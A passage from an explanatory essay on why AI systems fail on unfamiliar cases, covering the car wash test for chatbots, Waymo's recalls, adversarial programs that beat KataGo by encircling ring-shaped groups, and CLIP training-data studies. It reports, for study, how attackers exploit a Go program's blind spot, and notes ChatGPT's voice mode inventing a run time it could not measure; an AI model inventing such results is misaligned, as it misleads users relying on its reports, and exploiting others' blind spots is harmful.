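Opper, the software company that published Wunderlich's test, later polled newer models in *I Want to Wash My Car*, and 22 chose walking while 12 chose driving. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 chose driving, but Claude Opus 4.7 chose walking. One of the correct answers came from a system that searches the web, and it identified the question as the "car wash test". The poll took only one answer from each model, so it can't reliably rank them, but it does show that models still failed after the question was publicised. In other Opper polls with the same title, 31 of 48 votes were for walking when the car wash was 50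 yards away, and 44 of 46 were for driving when it was 8,500 metres away. The car has to be at the car wash in both cases, so the models seem to have been responding to the distance.

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how much the distance matters. According to the trade publication R&D World, an early result from this preprint was that distance affected the answer 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal of washing the car in six open models. The researchers replaced the distance with "100km away" and, separately, replaced washing the car with buying a coffee, then compared how much each change moved the model's answer. With vaguer replacements, such as "not far from my home", the factor was only 1.2 to 19, so the revised paper treats the comparison as qualitative.

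A second experiment needed no replacement wording. The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculated a score from the probabilities a model gave to the two answers:

s = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive)

A positive score favours walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, its score for the car wash would be negative at every distance. Instead, the car-wash scores followed the coffee-shop scores, shifted down by a roughly constant amount δ:

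s(car wash, distance) ≈ s(coffee shop, distance) + δ

| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Shortest tested distance favouring "drive" to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

A score of +4.9 means that Qwen3-32B gave "walk" about 134 times the probability of "drive". GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer, but its scores changed with distance in the same way as the other models' scores. It was right because its scores favoured walking only weakly, even for a trip to a coffee shop 10 metres away. A developer who tested only the car-wash question would conclude that this model had understood the requirement.

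Li and colleagues also built 100 pairs of questions that differ by a small edit. In one pair, changing a couch to a lamp means the buyer no longer needs a vehicle to take it home, so the answer should change. Claude Opus 4.6 took account of such requirements every time they applied, but also acted as if they applied in 18% of the cases where they didn't. The people who rated the questions made the same mistake about 10% of the time. All ten models tested made this mistake more often than they missed a real requirement, so a test containing only questions where a requirement applied would have made them all look better than they were.

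The ten models, in the versions available in July 2026, still had difficulty with questions about whether something had to be at the destination. They got 73% of these right, compared with at least 92% for each of the other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average. The models therefore still had this weakness on questions less famous than the original.

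Instructions that fix the original question don't reliably fix the weakness either. Jo's instruction to state the task before answering raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of correct answers from 0% to 85%. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up, reports that the same instruction got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the right answer in all 100 attempts. When the instruction was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind that companies use in products, it worked in none of 20 attempts with one prompt and six of 20 with the other. Li and colleagues tried three general instructions on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved a model's ability to tell when a requirement applied, by about four percentage points.

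### Clocks, timers and unfamiliar games

Reading a clock with hands is another task that most people learn as children. R&D World reports that, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, the best model read the clocks in a test called ClockBench correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Yet a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. These results are strong evidence that models' abilities were uneven at one moment, but a single clock-reading score can't show whether the gap is closing.

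R&D World also describes a user who asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run, stopped it seconds later, and was told that the run had taken 10 minutes and 12 seconds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the voice model had no tool for starting a timer. Giving it one would fix that failure, but the model could still invent an answer when it lacked another tool it needed.

The best evidence that unfamiliar tasks don't stay difficult comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Players receive no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. The foundation reports that the best AI score at launch was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

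All three results come from games that the developers could not download and train on. Such a rapid rise is hard to reconcile with the view that these systems can only repeat what they have seen. But the new games belong to a known type, and once the first examples were public, a developer could build thousands of similar games and train a model on them. A high score would then show that the model could handle new games of this type, but it would be weaker evidence of how the model handles types that nobody had thought to include.

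The software around the model also greatly affected the score. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, the program that connects a model to the games, and is the fairest figure for comparing companies. With a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day. Much of the remaining failure on the standard harness therefore came from how the model kept track of a long game, which in Firestone's terms is a failure of performance more than of competence.

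### Does looking for failures distort the picture?

Critics of these studies object that the researchers searched for failures. If a researcher tries a thousand questions and reports only the ten worst answers, readers can't tell how often an ordinary user would encounter such errors.

Wu and colleagues report that they had a strong reasoning model try each candidate question and kept the natural-sounding ones it got wrong. When a question was too easy for the model, they rewrote it to hide the trap better. They then tested 12 models. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided 54.8% of the traps, and eight avoided fewer than 30%. They say the test is designed to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often those weaknesses occur in everyday use.

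Li and colleagues tested some of the same models on 142 questions about unstated requirements, in a larger set that they wrote to cover many everyday situations:

| Model | Wu and colleagues' traps | Li and colleagues' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 87.0% |

Selection probably explains part of this difference, but not necessarily all of it, because Wu and colleagues also used a harder test format. They asked for help with impossible plans, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and a model passed only if it recognised the problem and declined to produce a plan. Li and colleagues mostly asked for a choice between two options. The harder format is still fair, since people do sometimes ask for help with plans that can't work.

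Building a test from questions that an old model failed can also make progress look faster than it is. Suppose an old model fails 50 of 1,000 questions, and a researcher turns those 50 into a test, on which the old model scores 0%. A new model also fails 50 of the 1,000, but only 20 of its failures are on the test. The other 30 are among the questions the researcher left out. The new model therefore scores 60% on the test, although it is no more accurate than the old one on the original 1,000 questions.

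Publicity has a similar effect, because developers can train on the published questions. A rising score on a famous list of failures is therefore weak evidence that the underlying weakness is going away. A low score is also weak evidence that failures are common. But the selected failures are still real, and one that a researcher can reproduce on demand matters to anyone whose work involves that kind of case.

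Li and colleagues partly avoided the problem with their 100 pairs. People chose which questions to keep, and the researchers fixed each batch before running any model on it. But the researchers had chosen the subject because of a question that chatbots were already known to get wrong, so even this test can't show how often odd errors occur in ordinary conversations. Measuring that would require sampling real conversations and checking the answers.

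### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars come closer to providing such a sample, because American regulators require companies to report crashes, and the companies know how many miles their cars have driven. Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared Waymo's crashes up to January 2025 with those of human drivers in the same areas.

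Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. The researchers took the human figures from police reports and adjusted them for unreported crashes and the kinds of road Waymo uses. The study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but Waymo employees wrote it.

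Insurance claims allow a comparison that doesn't depend on police reports. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles than they would have expected from human drivers. Waymo was involved in this study too, but a large improvement on human drivers is hard to dismiss when two kinds of record agree.

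The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes in 56.7 million miles, the 3/n rule would only support a fatal crash rate below about five per 100 million miles. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles.

### What Waymo's repairs covered

Waymo's cars generally drive carefully, but they have also made surprising mistakes. In December 2023, two of them hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. Waymo described what it changed after this and later failures in its recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and in its own account of the San Francisco power cut. Recalls of these cars are usually software updates.

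| Failure | Repair | What the repair covered |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars hit a towed pickup, December 2023 | Recall of 444 vehicles | Predicting how towed vehicles move |
| A car hit a utility pole in an alley, May 2024 | Recall of 672 vehicles | Poles and similar objects, and the mapping of road edges |
| Cars hit gates and chains at low speed | Recall of 1,212 vehicles, May 2025 | Gates, chains and similar barriers |
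| Cars passed stopped school buses, 2025 | Recall of 3,067 vehicles, December 2025 | Behaviour around stopped school buses |
| Cars stalled in a power cut, December 2025 | Update to the whole fleet | Recognising a power cut, and proceeding more decisively in one |

Each repair covered more than one incident but far from every unfamiliar situation. Learning how a towed truck moves doesn't teach a car to avoid a chain across a car park. A human driver who knows to avoid solid objects doesn't need separate lessons about poles, gates and chains.

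The school bus failures show that even a narrow error can be hard to fix. American drivers must generally stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus that was displaying these signals. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars, five of them after Waymo told the district it had updated the software. The district continued to report violations after the December recall, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

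Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, and Austin's buses carry cameras to catch them. To compare human drivers with Waymo's cars, we would need to know how often each encounters a stopped bus, which a count of violations doesn't include. Crash statistics don't help either, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash rate, however dangerous the manoeuvre. Waymo's crash record could therefore keep improving while its cars continued to pass stopped school buses.

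A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 left traffic lights dark across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go on. So many requests arrived at once that the workers fell behind, and the cars waited in the road for a reply. The failure depended on the number of simultaneous requests, so a test of one car at one dark junction would probably have missed it.

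## What did attempts to repair a superhuman Go program show?

Researchers can test repairs to KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go better than any person. Its code and networks are public, so they can change its training data or architecture and then attack the same weakness again over hundreds of games. Outsiders can't run a similar test on Waymo by putting an updated car back into the same power cut to see whether it does better.

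In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying all of them. Much of the skill is judging which groups will survive, often dozens of moves before any capture.

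KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search tries promising moves and likely replies, and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, which is roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

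Almost all of KataGo's training examples are positions from games it played against itself, a process called self-play. Training adjusts the network so that its suggested moves match the moves the search chose and its estimates match who won. A better network improves the search, which then produces better examples for the next round.

### A weak opponent that beats a strong program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network to predict replies, but had no direct access to the weights. It first played early, weaker versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as it began to win.

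The first opponent won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, in positions where the scoring rules for computer Go gave the opponent more points. Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing early, then repeated the attack. The new opponent exploited a much more serious weakness.

The opponent builds a small group, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring, or cyclic group. The opponent then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills its liberties. KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. It then loses so many stones that it usually loses the game.

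This opponent won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 72% when KataGo used 10 million. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players even at the lower setting. Yet the opponent plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. Human experts learned its strategy and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several leading programs.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post, cites such human victories as a reason not to call the programs superhuman. The dispute is partly about whether "superhuman" describes a program's usual results or its worst ones. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) propose a standard for the worst ones. They call a program "human-robust" in a given setting if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over some of its decisions and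 consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result. KataGo fails this test against trained opponents, because an amateur playing in its place would capture the stones inside the ring virtually every time.

According to the LessWrong post, KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects the cause is that the network learned a way of counting liberties that works for groups shaped like a branching tree but fails for rings. A convolutional network passes information between neighbouring points, one layer at a time. A branching group has only one route between any two stones, but in a ring a count could travel all the way round and include the same liberties twice. A group close to capture would then seem safe. If something like this happens, the counting method is a shortcut that works on nearly every group in self-play.

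### Adding examples of the weakness

The obvious repair is to add rings to the training data. From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original opponent stopped winning.

Retraining the opponent restored much of its success. Wang and colleagues' retrained version won 47% of games against KataGo's May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then attacked the networks of December 2023 and May 2024, which had received more than twice as much of the new training. They report in their introduction that an opponent retrained with 8% of the computation that had gone into the defended program won 92% of games. In their detailed results, the win rates against the May 2024 network are 75% at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, so the 92% probably applies to a KataGo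 that searches less. The winning strategy was still to attack a ring, though a larger and more oblong one.

Another of their opponents exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason and then could not recapture, because Go's superko rule forbids a move that recreates an earlier board position. It made this mistake although its network has an input that marks moves forbidden by the rule. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but did much worse against deeper search.

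Wu found that changing the version of the superko rule did not change the network's raw predictions in these positions. The rule almost never affects the best move, and similar shapes turn up harmlessly in real games. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from those games. The mistake takes only two or three moves to play out, so a search can find it much more easily than a threat to a ring.

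### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-written positions cover only known attacks, so Tseng and colleagues automated the process. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest opponent and the rest in self-play, then trained the opponent to beat the improved KataGo.

Each new version of KataGo soon beat the opponent it had trained against in over 95% of games at 256 visits, and usually beat the earlier opponents too. But the last opponent still won 42% of games against the final version at 65,536 visits. The researchers trained a separate opponent without using any of the intermediate versions. It started from a program that did not attack rings, learned to attack them anyway, and won 81% of games at 512 visits.

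The defence also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the original program beat the final defended one in 66% of games. Tseng and colleagues were more willing to trade some strength for robustness than Wu was in his own training run.

To a person, the rings in the different rounds look much alike and are about equally easy to deal with, but Wu points out that there are many kinds. The ring may enclose a large eye (an empty space that helps a group survive), a small one or none. Its stones may be tightly or loosely connected. The group inside it may be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may be racing to capture another group, making eyes of its own, or both. These four features allow 54 combinations, before counting the size of the ring or the number of liberties each group has. Once an opponent has found one kind that wins, it gains little by looking for others,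 so the nine rounds probably covered only a few.

This explains why the repair failed. It also shows that the network did not learn the general idea that a ring can be captured, since an amateur who understands that idea does not need a separate lesson for each of the 54 kinds.

### Replacing the convolutional network

If passing information between neighbouring points causes the miscounting, an architecture that can relate distant points directly might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. The program learned only from games against itself, and they estimate that at 32,768 visits it plays about as well as the best professionals.

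The transformer still had the weakness. Wang and colleagues' original opponent, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After some retraining, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies both papers, Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author, also beat the transformer himself by attacking a ring.

The experiment is good evidence that the weakness can occur without convolution. It is weaker evidence about what a larger transformer would do, because this one received 563 GPU-days of training (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), less than 3% of what the 2022 KataGo network received. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem. They also cite a hybrid of the two architectures that performed better on ring positions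 but still got some wrong.

KataGo's developers added support for transformers in a major release in 2026, and described them as generally much stronger than the existing architecture for the same amount of computation. Nobody appears to have published a test of how well KataGo's transformers judge rings. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited interview, lists circular groups among the things that Go programs still struggle with, but that does not settle how well the transformers judge them. Even a good result would be hard to interpret if the new networks had trained on the hand-written ring positions. A fair test would compare a transformer with a convolutional network trained on the same games, and train a new opponent against each.

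### Did the attacks become harder?

The repairs did make some attacks harder. The table uses Tseng and colleagues' estimates of training costs, which include the cost of any earlier network that the training started from:

| Program under attack | Its training, GPU-days | Opponent's training, GPU-days | Opponent's wins at 4,096 visits | Opponent's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no repair | 21,681 | 2,223 | 97% | not given |
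| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | 33,482 | 4,476 | 65% | 27% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | 41,511 | 3,671 | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 28,296 | 7,337 | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 563 | 2,632 | not given | 78% |

No opponent in the table did as well against a repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits as the first opponent did against the original. After nine rounds, the final opponent had used about a quarter as much computation as the program it was attacking, compared with a tenth in 2022. The opponent used against the transformer took more computation in total than the transformer itself, but most of that went into training the original opponent against KataGo. Adapting it to the transformer took only about 400 GPU-days.

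More search also helped, though not enough to make KataGo safe. After 1,401 GPU-days of training, the separate opponent that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But at low search, the defended program was easier to attack than the original. After about 500 GPU-days, this opponent was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits, a level the first opponent took longer to reach against the original.

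Defending against one fixed attack took little computation, but in the nine-round experiment, training the attackers used 18 times as much computation as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues think that quicker ways of generating varied attacks might eventually allow a full defence. The three repairs failed at the scale the researchers tried, but the results don't rule out a successful repair.

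### Why the researchers suspect self-play

Wang and colleagues' attack also worked on other leading Go programs, so the cause is probably something they share. Those programs most likely all use convolutional networks and self-play. Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer while keeping self-play did not remove the vulnerability, so self-play is a plausible cause.

In theory, idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo learns only from positions that both sides choose to enter. An opponent that misjudges rings in the same way cannot expose the error. If neither side tries to capture rings, misjudging them never loses a game, so training does not correct it.

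A game between the transformer and the professional Ryan Li offers a little more support. Li won after playing the "flying dagger", a complicated opening pattern that earlier Go programs had handled badly. KataGo had trained on hand-made positions to fix this weakness, but the transformer had not. The weakness seems to have come back in a new architecture trained by self-play, although one game is weak evidence. The transformer won the rematch, in which Li agreed to avoid the pattern.

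But ruling out convolution does not prove that self-play is responsible. Tseng and colleagues say the fault could lie in deep learning more generally. The nine rounds also show that a lack of rings in the training data can't be the whole explanation, since the defended program was trained on many of them and still lost to new kinds of ring.

A direct test would train two programs with the same architecture and the same amount of computation, one by self-play and one against a varied population of opponents. New opponents would then attack both. If only the self-play program lost its ring-shaped groups of stones, that would be strong evidence for the explanation. Tseng and colleagues suggest two training methods that might work. PSRO repeatedly adds new strategies to a pool and trains against mixtures of them. DeepNash, which its developers used for the board game Stratego, is designed to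 learn a strategy that is hard to exploit.

### Opponents who aren't searching for errors

Whether a program is human-robust depends on the opponents it faces. KataGo could fail that test against opponents trained to beat it and still pass against nearly everyone who plays it normally, because ordinary players have little reason to steer a game towards a ring of stones.

In July 2026 KataGo lost a match to a person who was apparently playing ordinary Go. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, losing the first game and winning the third by 11.5 points. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, the handicap was worth about 18 points. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points after cutting a large group of KataGo's stones in two. The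 reports describe him protecting his lead and choosing his fights carefully, and mention no attack on a ring.

The conditions also favoured him. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that Shin had five hours per game plus 30-second countdowns, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with two stones. The result still surprised many experts, who had thought one win would be a success. Some analysts had suggested that a person might need six stones, so they may have overestimated how far KataGo's ordinary play exceeds the best human play.

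In the match, the world's best player needed an 18-point start to win two games out of three. An opponent that plays poor Go used ring attacks to beat KataGo's May 2024 network more than half the time with no handicap, at both settings in the table. KataGo could reportedly consider 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds during the match, which falls between those two settings if variations are comparable to visits. The comparison is rough because KataGo changed between 2024 and 2026, but it shows that a program's strength against good players is a poor guide to its strength against an opponent built to exploit it.

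KataGo also makes mistakes that nobody has engineered. In *Analysing KataGo* (2024), it succeeded in 90.8% of matches against an exact solver on endgame puzzles. In February 2026, KataGo's project expanded its analysis of openings on the 9×9 board, resolving various blind spots and finding that some lines that had looked like draws were wins or losses. Mistakes like these need not be surprising, since positions that demand exact calculation are hard for people as well. The ring is different because amateurs find the right move easily.

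### From Go to other systems

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier places to make a program robust. On average, KataGo plays far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and self-play already trains the program against an opponent that is trying to win. If robustness is hard in Go, they expect it to be harder in open-ended uses.

Some features of the experiments made the attacks easier, though. The attackers could play as many games as they liked against a copy of the program that didn't change, whereas a company can update its system when it notices an attack. One bad mistake can also decide a game of Go, while a person may notice a chatbot's mistake in time to correct it.

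The results are most relevant when someone has a reason to search for errors, such as a fraudster trying to get past an automated check. They don't measure how often ordinary users will come across an error by chance. The two situations are connected, however. A weakness may take thousands of GPU-days to find, but someone who has read about it may then be able to reproduce the error without any further computing, as Pelrine's win shows.

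If self-play caused the weakness, we can infer less from it about image classifiers and chatbots, which learn mainly from material that people produced. But the network's failure to generalise from one kind of ring to another is more worrying for those systems, because it happened even after the network had trained on many games against opponents that attacked rings.

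## Does more or better training data remove the failures?

The most direct response to an odd error is to change the training data, as in retraining KataGo on rings. Developers can do this in at least four ways: by collecting more examples of the same kinds, collecting new kinds of examples, adding examples aimed at a known failure, or arranging the examples so that only a general rule gives the right answers. Image models provide the best evidence for comparing these remedies. Some of their training collections are public, so researchers can remove part of a collection, retrain the model and see what it can no longer do.

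### What made CLIP more robust

CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on 400 million captioned pictures, handles unfamiliar pictures much better than earlier networks. On new photographs collected to match ImageNet's, most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP lost about 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible reasons for CLIP's advantage: the number of training pictures, the range of pictures, the captions used in training, the wording of the labels at test time, and the training objective, which rewards the network for matching each picture to its own caption.

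A model with better ordinary accuracy usually does better on unfamiliar pictures too, so the researchers had to separate robustness from accuracy. They used the kind of straight line that Miller and colleagues found between the two accuracies, and measured how far a model lies above the line for ImageNet models:

effective robustness = accuracy on the changed pictures − accuracy that the line predicts

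Earlier experiments had shown that randomly removing training pictures moves a model down the line but not off it, so the number of pictures could not explain why CLIP was above the line.

To test whether captions make CLIP robust, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one network on the captions and another on ordinary labels for the same pictures, and the captions added no robustness. They then took 15 million other Flickr pictures, on which CLIP's method does produce a robust model, and trained a network mostly on the pictures alone. Its only labels came from searching the captions for the names of ImageNet categories, which gave a usable label for about 11% of the pictures. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the changed sets. A CLIP model trained on the same collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The wording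 of the labels and the training objective also made little or no difference, which left the range of pictures as the remaining explanation for CLIP's robustness.

Training on more pictures of the same kinds therefore moves a model along the line, while training on a different range of pictures can move it above the line. The researchers attribute the gain to diversity, but the ImageNet and Flickr collections differ in many ways, and no experiment varied diversity alone. CLIP's training pictures might simply have included the sketches and paintings that are meant to be unfamiliar in the tests.

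### Taking the sketches out of the training data

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, checked this with LAION-400M, a public collection that other groups have used to train CLIP models. It contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in a standard test of sketches, while ImageNet contained near-duplicates of 0.04%. The researchers removed LAION's internal duplicates, added ImageNet's pictures, and then deleted every picture that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet picture did.

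This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures. A CLIP model trained on the rest was 44.8% accurate on the sketches, down from 50.2% with the full set. A model trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary pictures would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches, so CLIP kept roughly 85% of its advantage.

But deleting a sketch of a dog leaves sketches of cats in the collection. In a second study, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole style. They labelled thousands of pictures by hand as photographs, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous, and used the labels to train a classifier. It extracted 57 million photographs from LAION. They also removed misplaced pictures from the tests, then trained CLIP models on collections of equal size:

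| Training pictures (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

After renditions were filtered out of its training data, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them. The proportion lost was about the same with 4 million training pictures as with 57 million, so adding photographs did not close the gap. A model that had never seen a rendition might score even lower than 17.8%, because the filtering was imperfect. The researchers set their classifier so that 98% of the pictures it accepted as photographs were photographs, which means about a million of the 57 million could be something else.

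The two papers' measurements are compatible, although the 2024 paper presents its result as a direct challenge to the 2023 one. A network that has never seen a sketch of a dog might still recognise one by combining what it learned about dogs from photographs with what it learned about drawing from sketches of other things, but it would struggle if it had seen no sketches at all. The 2023 paper raises this possibility as an open question, and neither experiment tests it directly.

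Much of CLIP's robustness therefore comes from training on more kinds of picture, so that fewer test pictures are unfamiliar. This is as useful as generalisation for someone who needs a system that recognises sketches, but it gives less reason to expect good results on kinds of picture missing from the web. The models did generalise somewhat, since those that had seen more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. We also cannot conclude that a person in the model's place would have done better, because people grow up surrounded by drawings.

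### How many examples a rare concept needs

A wide collection can include a concept and still contain very few examples of it. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five training collections of 3 million to 400 million captioned pictures. They compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, some of which classify or retrieve pictures and some of which generate them. Performance on a concept followed the logarithm of its frequency:

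accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

Equal gains in accuracy therefore go with equal multiples of data. The values of a and b vary between models, but suppose that a model is 30% accurate on concepts with 100 pictures and that each tenfold increase adds 10 points:

| Pictures of the concept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 70% |

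Suppose a concept has 100 pictures in a collection of 400 million. If a developer enlarges the whole collection and keeps the same mix, raising accuracy on this concept from 30% to 70% takes 4 trillion pictures. A developer who knows that the concept is rare can instead add 999,900 pictures of it, which makes the collection only 0.25% larger. But more than two-thirds of the concepts in the study had almost negligible frequencies. Bringing each of them up to a million pictures would take about 2.7 billion pictures, and would still help only with concepts that somebody had listed.

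This calculation assumes that the relation between concepts within one collection also holds as the collection grows. It may not, because a model also learns about related concepts from a larger collection. Rare concepts may also be harder for reasons other than their rarity. Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training pictures that most resembled the tests, and the relation remained, which ruled out that resemblance as the explanation.

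They also built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, but larger models were catching up. Among these, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.58 extra points on the rare concepts. At that rate, a model that improved from 70% to 80% on ImageNet would reduce a 20-point gap to about 14. Few people could identify a wormsnake either, so the results also concern ignorance more than surprising errors.

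### When fixing one shortcut strengthens another

Adding examples of a known failure takes far fewer resources than enlarging everything, but it can lead a network to rely on another shortcut. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) named this effect after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They made pictures of cars for networks to sort into urban types, such as sedans, and country types, such as trucks. Each picture also had an urban or country background and an extra object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each independently matched the type of car 95% of the time.

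One repair discards training pictures until a shortcut no longer predicts the answer. The table gives the accuracies implied by the drops the researchers report:

| Training | Usual mix | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Balanced for background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Balanced for object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
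| Balanced for both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

The ordinary network did worse than guessing when both cues were misleading. Such pictures make up only 0.25% of the usual mix, so these failures add less than 0.2 percentage points to its error rate. Balancing the backgrounds removed the dependence on them, but accuracy on pictures with an unusual object fell by 30 points. With the background no longer useful, the object was the best easy cue left, since it still matched the car 95% of the time.

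Balancing the backgrounds also doubled accuracy on pictures where both cues were misleading, so the repair did more than exchange one error for another. Balancing both cues removed most of the difference in accuracy between kinds of picture, but accuracy was poor on all of them, probably because this method keeps only about 1% of the training pictures. Other methods that used labels for both cues did better. One, which trains on all the pictures, was 86.8% to 89.4% accurate on every kind.

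Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet. Many of the training pictures in its "carton" category, which covers cardboard boxes, carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every test picture, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. In one example, the watermark changed the network's answer for a picture of a goldfish from "goldfish" to "carton". Nobody would have predicted this error from the ordinary test score, because none of the carton pictures in that test has the watermark.

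Much larger training sets reduced the problem but did not remove it. CLIP models trained on 400 million to 2 billion pictures still lost about 4 to 5 points. Their training sets also contained watermarked cartons, so the added data included more examples of the same shortcut.

When the researchers tried to repair one shortcut at a time, the evidence of a Whac-A-Mole effect was weaker for ImageNet than for the cars. For example, after they retrained a network's last layer on pictures with altered textures, the watermark's effect on carton accuracy grew from 30 to 36 points. But ImageNet's standard test has only 50 pictures per category, so the increase amounts to three pictures. Many of the other increases were also small.

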